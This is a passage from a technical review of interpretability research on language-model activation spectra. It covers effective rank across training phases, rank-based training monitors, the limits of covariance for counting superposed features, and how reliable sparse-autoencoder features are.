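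Oskin excluded runs whose participation ratio had collapsed, so the table can't show that every reduction in the ratio is harmless. More than half of the runs with readable layers failed. A version of the penalty that trained each layer to match the final probabilities, instead of the direction of the scores, reduced quality. As its strength increased, LAMBADA accuracy fell from 27% to 14% and perplexity rose from 19 to 28.

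### Three phases of pretraining

During pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, the loss falls almost steadily. Li and colleagues found that the covariance effective rank does not. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models, and ran up to 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint. From each text they kept the last token's vector at the last layer, so a massive first token can't explain the result. The effective rank went through three phases:

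1. **Collapse.** While the learning rate is still being raised to its full value, the activations quickly concentrate in a few directions. The model's output at this stage is repetitive and ignores the context.
2. **Expansion.** The effective rank grows two- to threefold and the spectral exponent falls, so the variance spreads over more directions.
3. **Selective compression.** Variance concentrates in the leading directions again, and the effective rank declines.

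The pattern held across model sizes, text samples and layers. OLMo-2-7B seems to go through further expansion and compression late in its training, so the number of phases isn't fixed at three. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a similar sequence in Pythia-1.4B using a separate measure of dimension, which drops sharply, recovers, and then declines late in training.

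Li and colleagues then compared the phases with what the models could do. To measure memorisation, they used an "∞-gram" model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the language model's probabilities for the answers and the ∞-gram model's. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the matching stretch was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases, so the score mostly measures how well a language model has learned which short phrases are common.

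The memorisation score rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on the SciQ science questions improved through both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low until the memorisation score levelled off, then rose sharply, so most of the improvement came while the effective rank was falling.

These links are correlations over time, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. A model learns many things in sequence, and any two of them will coincide with some part of a curve that falls, rises and falls again. To show that compression helps with factual questions, someone would have to prevent compression and find that accuracy doesn't rise.

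### Why the phases might arise

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a model small enough to analyse. It turns an input $s$ into a vector $f(s)$ by a linear map, and multiplies that vector by a weight vector $w_i$ to get the score of each class $i$, much as a language model scores tokens. Training with cross-entropy loss changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\sum_s\left(\mathbf 1[y(s)=i]-p_i(s)\right)f(s),$$

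where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_i(s)$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, and $\mathbf 1[y(s)=i]$ is 1 if $i$ is the right answer and 0 otherwise. Each example therefore pulls the weight vector of its own class towards $f(s)$ and pushes the others away. A common class gets many more such pulls than a rare one, so the model learns it first.

The model first separates the common classes, and the main directions of the weights and the representations align. The representations then spread out as the predictions for these classes become more confident, which raises the effective rank. Finally, the model begins to separate the rare classes. It has fewer dimensions than classes, so it has to reuse existing directions. Most of the new information goes into the strongest direction, and the effective rank falls.

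Li and colleagues explain the last step by a tendency for each direction to grow in proportion to its current size. That can't be the full explanation, because if every direction grows by the same factor, each direction's share of the variance stays the same, and so does the effective rank. The strongest direction has to grow by a larger factor than the others.

Control runs support the role of the two conditions. The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, and also when there were enough dimensions for every class. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error gave an expansion that levelled off without compressing. Language models meet both conditions, since a few tokens are very common and the vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions. Pythia-1B, for example, has 2,048 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. The toy model therefore offers a plausible cause,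 but the interventions tested it only within the toy model. That model has no attention or nonlinear layers, and its analysis assumes that learning from one input doesn't affect the output for another.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions. Li and colleagues followed Tülu-3.1-8B, a version of Llama 3.1, through three stages of this training. The effective rank increased during supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. It decreased during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model is rewarded for answers that a program can check.

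They also tested the model on competition maths problems before and after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. After training, it was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. This suggests its answers had become better on average and less varied, which would fit a narrower spread of activations.

One 8-billion-parameter model went through all three stages, always in the same order and with different data for each, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data or the order. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps the model explore different solutions, but they didn't test this by changing the rank and measuring how varied the answers were.

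### Width, batch size and optimiser

Jha and Reagen measured how much of the extra space in a wider layer the activations use. They trained LLaMA-style models of three sizes, each with eight MLP widths, from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. They then fitted power laws of the form (dimensions used) $\propto D^{b}$, where $D$ is the MLP width.

| Base model | Effective rank, exponent $b$ | Participation ratio, exponent $b$ | Change in participation ratio when width doubles |
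|---|---|---|---|
| 70M parameters | 0.87 | 0.44 | × 1.36 |
| 130M parameters | 1.07 | 0.60 | × 1.52 |
| 250M parameters | 0.87 | 0.41 | × 1.33 |

The effective rank grows almost in proportion to the width, but the participation ratio grows much more slowly, so most of the added dimensions carry little variance. The experiment is controlled, so the width is the cause. But the precise exponents for the participation ratio are doubtful. In the smallest and largest models, width explains only about a quarter of the variation in the participation ratio, and with eight widths for each, that is compatible with no growth.

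Jha and Reagen recommend narrower layers, or pruning that removes the low-variance directions, but their measurements don't establish that this is safe. In the ablations by Li and colleagues, the directions a model could lose without harm to its answers were the top ones. Similar ablations are needed to test whether the low-variance directions of a wide MLP are useful.

Batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update of its weights, also affects the spectrum. Liu and colleagues trained 12-layer models with batch sizes from 1 to 32, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and compared the models once they had reached the same loss, meaning they predicted text equally well on average. The models' activation spectra still differed systematically between batch sizes. Models with the same batch size but different random seeds had much more similar spectra, so the difference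 isn't just variation between runs.

The tail of the spectrum early in training also indicated which batch sizes would be efficient. Liu and colleagues fitted the spectral exponent over a fixed range of positions and compared it with the total number of tokens each run needed to reach the target loss. Runs with a flatter tail needed fewer tokens. Within a model design, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers, the largest of which had 3.57 billion parameters.

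These correlations are less secure than they look because each comes from only a handful of batch sizes. With four batch sizes, a random order would give a perfect correlation one time in 24. The result was consistent across many designs, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 12-layer models. In 36-layer models, the deepest layer measured gave the strongest correlation, while early and middle layers gave weak or contradictory ones. The correlation also doesn't show that the tail affects efficiency, because batch size influences both. Flattening the tail by some other means might not save any tokens.

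The effect of batch size on the spectrum depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Liu and colleagues compared Adam, the usual choice, with Muon, which makes the singular values of each update nearly equal. Batch size affected the spectrum under both, but more strongly under Muon. Muon also concentrated more of the variance in the leading directions. Comparisons of models' spectra should therefore account for batch size and optimiser as well as architecture.

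### Rank as a health check

Image encoders can fail by collapsing into a few dimensions, so a falling rank has become a popular warning sign, which some practitioners now use for language models. Wang tested this sign by damaging Qwen3-0.6B in known ways. Each run trained the model for 1,000 steps on instructions and answers, with three random seeds per condition. Wang took the measurements on normalised vectors from the last layer, using text the model never trained on.

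| Training | Held-out loss | Covariance effective rank | Centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 175 | 813 |
| Eight examples, repeated | 4.43 | 329 | 878 |
| Learning rate 15 times too high | 3.15 | 183 | lower than healthy |
| One narrow type of question | 2.59 | 179 | 816 |

Training on eight repeated examples raised the held-out loss by 75% and nearly doubled the effective rank, so treating a high rank as a sign of health would have meant choosing the worst model. The excessive learning rate also damaged the model, but it lowered the centred RankMe and the 95%-energy rank, and the small rise in effective rank was within the variation between seeds.

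With the repeated examples, the largest eigenvalue fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the leading direction's share fell from 13% to 9%. Because the vectors all have the same length, the total variance also gives their average cosine similarity. This fell from 0.37 to 0.20, which means the damaged model's vectors for unfamiliar text had spread apart. Wang does not establish why. The link between the training fault and the change in rank is experimental, but it was tested on only one small model, and the evidence that rank can rise comes from one kind of fault.

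### An early warning that came too late

Since damage can move the rank in either direction, Wang built a monitor that watches for both. It tracks five statistics, including the centred RankMe, the effective rank and the 95%-energy rank. For each of them it computes the deviation from healthy training, $z_t$, in standard deviations, and accumulates it:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1}+z_t-0.5).$$

A second sum, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, detects decreases. Small fluctuations cancel out, but a lasting shift makes one of the sums grow until it crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm.

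Wang trained a healthy model for 300 steps and then continued it in four ways. One continuation stayed healthy, one repeated examples, one used an excessive learning rate, and one switched to maths problems at a high learning rate. Wang set the thresholds using the healthy runs from two seeds and tested them on the third, rotating so that each seed was used for testing once. This gave nine damaged test runs and three healthy ones.

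The monitor raised an alarm in all nine damaged runs, within 10 to 60 steps. But a simple check of the loss on held-out text was at least as fast in eight of them, and in the ninth the monitor was only one measurement, or 10 steps, faster. The monitor also raised false alarms in all three healthy runs. The healthy seeds differed from each other by more than the usual fluctuation within a run, so thresholds based on two of them didn't work for the third. When Wang measured each run against its own starting point instead, two of the three false alarms remained and the monitor never raised an alarm before the loss check did.

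Held-out loss in a language model needs no labels beyond the text itself, so there is little reason to prefer rank for detecting problems. The direction in which rank changes can still help diagnose them. A rise in RankMe was the first sign of the repeated examples, and a monitor that checked only for a fall missed them.

Even an accurate alarm would not distinguish harm from intended change, because what counts as harm depends on what the model is for. In the runs that switched to maths, loss on the maths problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.58 to 2.98.

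More fundamentally, a fall in rank is ambiguous because it means that the variance has become less even, which can happen when a network strengthens a useful direction or when it loses others. Pythia's effective rank fell while its accuracy on factual questions was rising, and Tülu's fell during a stage that made it better at maths. Oskin's models with readable layers lost almost half their participation ratio, but their scores held steady.

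Extreme values are more informative. Among the ordinary training runs that failed in Oskin's experiment, one had a participation ratio between 1 and 5 in its early layers, where the usable runs had much higher ratios. Another failed run had an unusually high ratio, above 130, in the middle of the network. It is useful to compare a run with healthy runs of the same model at the same layer and stage of training. A ratio far above or below theirs is a reason to check the loss and the outputs.

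## What the measurements cannot show about individual features

A change in a layer's participation ratio leaves open whether the network has gained or lost any features. Suppose a network represents $n$ features by vectors of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular polygon in a plane. Each input activates exactly one feature, with strength 1, and all features are equally common. The activations are then just the corners $w_1,\dots,w_n$. For every $n$ from 3 upwards, the corners average to zero and their covariance matrix is

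$$C=\frac1n\sum_i w_iw_i^\top=\frac12 I.$$

| | 3 features | 12 features | 300 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance effective rank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding rate at $\epsilon^2=0.5$, in nats | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Rate reduction, grouped by the true feature | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Distance between neighbouring corners | 1.73 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The stable rank, the 95%-energy rank and RankMe are also 2 in every column. The rate reduction is the same in every column too, even when it is computed with the true labels. The whole set has a coding rate of $\ln 3$, and each group is a single vector with a rate of $\frac12\ln 5=0.805$, however many groups there are. Yet learning which feature is active gives 1.10 nats of information when there are three features and 5.70 nats when there are 300.

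### Any number of features fits the same covariance

The same thing happens with any covariance matrix. Take $m$ uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, and let their directions be the columns of $W$, so that the activations have covariance $WW^\top$. Now choose any matrix $Q$ with $m$ perpendicular rows of length 1 and $n>m$ columns. The matrix $WQ$ has $n$ columns, and

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top=WQQ^\top W^\top=WW^\top.$$

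So $n$ features along these new directions give exactly the same covariance as the original $m$. If a covariance matrix has rank $r$, there must be at least $r$ such features, but the matrix sets no upper limit on their number.

Good packing makes the problem worse. Shi and colleagues review a lower limit on how much $n$ directions of length 1 must overlap in $d$ dimensions:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\ge\frac{n(n-d)}{d}.$$

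The pentagon reaches its limit of 7.5. A set of directions reaches the limit exactly when $WW^\top=\frac nd I$, an arrangement called a tight frame. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the arrangement with the least total overlap is therefore the one with a flat spectrum. A layer with this arrangement would have a participation ratio of $d$ whether it held twice as many features as dimensions or a thousand times as many.

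If we know the feature directions, we can compute how much of a dimension each feature gets. Shi and colleagues define a feature's capacity as $\|w_i\|^4/\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$, which is 1 for a direction perpendicular to all the others. Each of the polygon's $n$ corners has a capacity of $2/n$, so the capacities add up to 2 for any $n$. The participation ratio is also 2, so we would need the individual capacities to recover $n$.

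### Five limits, and which methods they bind

Eigenvectors are perpendicular and there are at most $d$ of them. In the triangle the features are 120° apart, so at most one of them can lie along an eigenvector. Any method that returns perpendicular directions will miss some features when the features are not perpendicular.

Where eigenvalues are equal, the axes are also arbitrary. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid eigenvectors for the polygon, and the pair a program returns depends on random variation in the sample. Eigenvectors computed separately from two halves of the data would span the same plane but point in different directions within it.

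Rotating the activations changes none of the scores. This is desirable in the residual stream, but it means the scores can't be used to tell whether features line up with neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features that each have their own neuron. After a 45° rotation, both neurons respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated things), but the features are still at right angles and nothing is in superposition. Polysemantic neurons can appear even in a layer with more than enough neurons for its features, because random initial weights may place several features on the same neuron at the start of training.

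Rare features contribute little variance. A feature that is on with probability $p$, at strength 1, has a variance of $p(1-p)$. If it is on for one token in 10,000, its variance is 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for a feature that is on half the time. The rare feature would have to be 50 times as strong to have the same variance.

Finally, correlated features merge into shared components. If two features at right angles each have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, and the eigenvectors lie at 45° to both features. With $\rho=0.9$, one component holds 95% of the variance and matches neither feature. When the variances are exactly equal, even a correlation of 0.01 puts the eigenvectors at 45° to the features.

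Some methods for splitting activation space avoid part of this limitation. Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) searches for perpendicular subspaces in which points have close neighbours, and a mixture of factor analysers (MFA) fits many small Gaussian regions.

| Limit | Covariance methods | NDM | MFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most $d$ perpendicular directions | Yes | Yes | No, there can be more regions than dimensions |
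| Arbitrary axes | Where eigenvalues are equal | Inside each block | Inside each region |
| Rare features are hard to detect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partly correlated features merge | Yes | If they are strongly dependent | Less often, since each combination can have its own region |
| Features that always occur together merge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NDM would keep the whole polygon in one two-dimensional block, because it treats mutually exclusive features as a group. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many corners the polygon has. MFA could easily find the three corners of a triangle. But if the polygon had 300 corners and each coordinate had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, neighbouring corners would be only about two standard deviations apart, so their regions would blur into a ring. If the triangle had the same noise and the sample were large, TwoNN would give about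 2 for both polygons, because at small distances it measures the dimension of the noise.

More data helps only to a limited extent with rare features. A feature active once in a million tokens appears about 100 times in the 100 million activations that Shafran and colleagues used for each mixture, whereas the regions in their largest mixtures averaged 3,000 activations each.

In some cases, no method can determine from an activation which features are active. The triangle's three directions add up to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that if inputs could activate all three features equally, the activation would be the same as when none is active, and no decoder could distinguish the two.

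### What a steep spectrum reveals about redundancy

A spectrum may still be evidence of how a network encodes its features in general. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a layer as a noisy communication channel. Its code can be dense, packing in as much information as possible, or redundant, spreading each message over several neurons so that it survives damage. In their account, neurons are polysemantic partly because of this spreading and partly because there are too few of them.

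The main example is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off a fraction $D$ of the neurons. If a network loses that fraction of its information at each of $N$ layers, $(1-D)^N$ of it is left at the end. An error-correcting code can repair the damage at each layer and keep about $1-D$ of the information throughout. With 20% dropout and five layers, about 33% of the information is left without the code and about 80% with it.

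Marshall and Kirchner infer redundancy from the spectral exponent $\alpha$. They estimate that a layer with $m$ neurons has a capacity of

$$C_\alpha\approx C-\alpha\,m\ln(m/e),$$

where $C$ is the capacity of the densest code. The second term has the form of a sum of the logarithms of $k^{-\alpha}$ over all $m$ positions, since $\ln m!\approx m\ln(m/e)$. A steeper spectrum therefore means a lower capacity and, in their interpretation, more redundancy. In an image autoencoder the exponent started slightly above 1, fell below 1 in the middle layers and rose again at the end. More dropout generally made the spectrum steeper. In GPT-2 XL the exponent never rose above 1.

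The dropout experiment is the best evidence for this account because it deliberately changes the noise. But the account does not hold for spectra in general. The triangle and the 300-cornered polygon have the same flat spectrum, but an error of 0.011 can turn one of the polygon's 300 features into its neighbour, while the triangle tolerates errors of up to 0.87.

A steep spectrum can also occur without any redundancy. If each of 1,000 features has its own neuron and the $k$-th feature has variance $1/k$, the exponent is exactly 1, yet removing a neuron removes its feature completely. A steep slope may therefore mean only that some features are more common or stronger than others.

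Marshall and Kirchner fitted the exponent to components 10 to 50, but the formula assumes a power law over the whole layer, and they acknowledge that later layers deviate from a power law. Comparing exponents between versions of one network trained on the same data still seems reasonable. However, a single exponent is poor evidence of how redundant a layer is, and it can't identify a particular feature.

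### When principal components do reflect the features

The usual picture of superposition treats overlap between features as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap can help when features are correlated. Suppose two words always occur together, so their strengths are equal, $f_1=f_2=f$. Store both along the same axis, each with a vector of length $1/\sqrt2$. Projecting the activation back onto the first word's vector gives

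$$\tfrac12f_1+\tfrac12f_2=f,$$

which is the right answer, and half of it comes from the other word. The two vectors have a total squared length of 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own axis. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the cheaper arrangement.

Principal component analysis stores correlated data in this way. An autoencoder with no nonlinearity learns the leading principal components, and Prieto and colleagues found that one with a ReLU tends to do much the same when its hidden layer has few dimensions or when it trains with weight decay. In a small test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when the hidden layer had fewer than six dimensions, in pairs pointing in opposite directions when it had six to ten, and each on its own axis when it had 12. The features and their correlations were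 the same each time, so the geometry depended on the width of the layer.

They then trained autoencoders to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage from Wikipedia. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98. "Christmas" lay near December, so a mention of December helped the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas". The autoencoder could barely recover "Beatles" on its own, but related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles".

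Principal components can reflect real relations between features without isolating the features. The twelve months are roughly the polygon with $n=12$, so the two leading components locate the plane, but neither is a month. Prieto and colleagues could draw the circle because they knew which vector belonged to which word, and someone with only the activations would not know that.

A circle of twelve points may represent twelve features that are each present or absent, or one angle that takes twelve values. Networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face arrange the numbers in a circle because they need sines and cosines for the calculation, even though the numbers aren't correlated in the training data. Keeping only the directions for the sines and cosines preserved 94% accuracy, and removing them left 3%. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often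 the features occur together, but this again requires knowing the features.

Even in these autoencoders, most of the overlapping words could not be decoded linearly. In a model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a test for linear decoding despite overlapping with others, but 4,073 words needed the nonlinearity. The proportions could be very different in a language model, which also has to represent word order and pass information to later layers.

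### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the assumption of perpendicular directions and can have many more directions than the layer has dimensions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, build a feature count on one. If $z_{i,s}$ is the coefficient of dictionary direction $i$ on input $s$, they compute each direction's share of the total and take the exponential of the entropy:

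$$p_i=\frac{\sum_s|z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s|z_{j,s}|},\qquad F=\exp\Big(-\sum_ip_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. $F$ has the same formula as the covariance effective rank, but with dictionary directions in place of principal components. For the polygon, an ideal SAE has one direction per corner and each $p_i$ is $1/n$, so $F$ equals the number of corners, 3 for the triangle and 300 for the large polygon, which cannot be determined from the covariance.

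Bereska and colleagues decided against using eigenvalues because a covariance matrix computed from $N$ neurons has rank at most $N$, so it could never indicate more features than neurons. That is right for the covariance of the activations. They also apply the argument to the SAE's coefficients, where it is too strong, because the coefficients have passed through a ReLU. In the ideal SAE for the polygon, exactly one coefficient is active at a time, and the ReLU allows the covariance matrix of the coefficients to have rank $n-1$ even though the activations have only two dimensions.

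They tested the count on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons. The count had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value computed from the networks' weights. In networks trained on a small logic task, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing when the penalty was weak.

In one MLP layer of a small language model, Pythia-70M, 21,000 dictionary directions were active. The paper's text gives a count of 5,600, but a figure caption gives 10,000 for what appears to be the same layer. Bereska and colleagues sensibly recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings. Using entropy also brings back an earlier limitation, because rare features add very little to the count. If two features have shares of 99% and 1%, $F$ is only 1.06.

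Dropout reduced the count by up to half in small networks. This fits the coding-theory account, since a network that spreads each feature over several neurons has room for fewer features. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may have learned less. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist inputs designed to fool it, tended to raise the count on easy tasks or in large networks and to lower it on hard tasks or in small ones. An earlier hypothesis, that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, predicts a lower count in every case.

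### Curved concepts in pieces

The count's accuracy depends on the dictionary. The SAEs described earlier, with 4, 8 and 24 directions, divide a circle into arcs. If the points are evenly spaced, $F$ would be about 4, 8 or 24 for the same circle, depending on the SAE.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same effect in a real model, at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week. An SAE could represent the curve that such a concept forms with a few directions that span the space around it, or it could shatter the curve, giving each stretch its own direction. The five SAE designs they trained did something in between, which they call dilution. Each SAE used many partly redundant directions, each covering a region of the curve.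 The variance explained kept rising as the researchers added directions, even when there were well more directions than dimensions spanned by the curve. Among the directions that represented years, some responded to the final digit and others to the decade.

A researcher who reads one direction at a time will therefore see fragments. Bhalla and colleagues instead group directions by when they are active. They record each direction as on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$) and fit the model

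$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_ih_is_i\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often direction $i$ is active overall. A positive $J_{ij}$ means two directions are active together more often than their overall rates predict, and a negative one means they tend not to be active together, as is often true of different pieces of a curve. For colours, days and temperatures, these couplings recovered the right groups, but the angles between directions did not. That comparison used only three directions per concept, so it is suggestive at best. The method also found a new group that tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

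Grouping doesn't remove the ambiguity of the polygon, because twelve separate features that never occur together would exclude each other just as twelve pieces of one circle do. An experiment on the model can help. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations smoothly from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly too.

These limits are not a reason to abandon SAEs. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by the same researchers, the interpretability company Goodfire describes one direction for cold weather and another for extreme heat at opposite ends of the temperature curve. Each label is correct for its part of the curve. Goodfire still considers such directions useful if people keep their limits in mind, though it is also developing new designs to find curves directly.

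### Important directions that don't recur

In models with massive activations, Delisle and Tan found that the most important directions in an SAE's dictionary were less likely to reappear in another training run than directions picked at random. They ranked directions by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted each one from the SAE's reconstruction. In the five most affected models, an average of 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random directions. If dictionary directions were the network's own features, training the SAE again from another random start should recover them, and should recover the most important ones most reliably.

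The cause is the huge principal direction that massive activations create. An SAE can reconstruct a signal of size $a$ along (1, 0) with one direction. It can also use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a coefficient of $0.83a$, because the second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, so different runs learn different sets of directions. Deleting the first direction of the pair leaves $(0.5a, -0.67a)$, which adds an error at right angles to the signal. Errors of this kind seem to cause most of the damage when a direction is deleted. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each direction at right angles to the signal, and the loss rose by 88–100% as much as when they removed the whole direction.

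The proposed remedy is to train the SAE with the dominant direction removed and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 directions that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, penalizing the size of the coefficients also worked well, because the pair in the example needs coefficients totaling $1.67a$, while a single direction needs only $a$. Much of the worst instability is therefore avoidable. But across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of directions recurred even after the fix, so a large part of any dictionary still depends on the run.

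### Doubtful features for reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested directions that would look convincing on the usual evidence. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 SAE directions that were most clearly more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each direction into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the directions became more active.

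A sparsity penalty could favour recurring cues, such as the word "wait" in reasoning text. Suppose the cue has strength 1 along one direction, and the text's other content has the same total strength but varies randomly over many directions. If the directions are perpendicular and the penalty is 0.2, the best sparse code shrinks every coefficient by 0.1 and sets those smaller than 0.1 to zero. The cue's coefficient becomes 0.9. If the other content covers four directions, the code keeps about 72% of its squared length. If it covers 400, its coefficients are typically about 0.05, and the code keeps only about 1%. The activations may well contain information about the reasoning, but if that information is spread over many directions, the sparse code discards most of it and keeps the recurring word.

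Inserted words didn't activate some of the directions. For these, Ma and colleagues had another language model write counterexamples, which were texts without reasoning that activated the direction and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 directions they tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

The 45–90% figure includes small effects, and each direction's category depends on its strongest effect across several ways of inserting words. In the 14 combinations with Gemma-3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect, which is enough to make the usual selection method unreliable. The search for counterexamples is so persistent that it might also find them for directions with a clear and useful meaning, and "none of 248" would be more informative next to a score for such directions. Ma and colleagues also limit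 their conclusion to single directions, because a network could spread information about reasoning over many of them.

### Evidence for a claim about one feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that people make about a feature. Each needs evidence of its own:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the feature | Labelled inputs, and a decoder that beats a guess made without the activations |
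| We can read the feature accurately | A stated type of decoder, and its accuracy on new inputs |
| This direction belongs to the feature | Assumptions that allow only one answer, and the same direction in repeated runs |
| The reconstruction can replace the activations | Unchanged behaviour when the model runs on the reconstruction |
| The network uses the feature | An intervention that changes the output through the proposed pathway |
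| The feature explains the computation | Correct predictions for experiments that played no part in finding it |

Labels are the easiest addition to a geometric measurement, but they can mislead. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable networks with random weights make "A and B" readable for every pair of on/off features. A decoder for "French and about food" might therefore succeed even if the model never learned that combination. Running the same decoder on an untrained copy of the network would test this.

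Identifying a feature's direction requires an assumption as well as data. The triangle's three activations could come from three features that are active one at a time, or from two perpendicular features that take positive and negative values. Both descriptions are exact, but the first needs one nonzero coefficient per input and the second needs 1.67 on average, so SAE training favors the first. If the shape had 300 corners, describing each activation by the sine and cosine of an angle would seem more natural than using 300 separate features, even though it is less sparse. Shi and colleagues also cite an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse.

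High scores on standard SAE tests are weak evidence about individual features. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points, and that these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Any claim based on such a test should therefore include the score for nearly random directions.

Only interventions give direct evidence that the network uses a feature, but deleting a direction from an SAE's reconstruction can break a cancellation that exists only inside the SAE. It is safer to change the model's own activation, compare the effect with that of changing other directions of similar variance, and check whether the change activates dormant pathways. To test whether a direction represents French, one would also want French texts on many topics, texts in other languages with a few French words,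 and a second SAE that finds the same direction.
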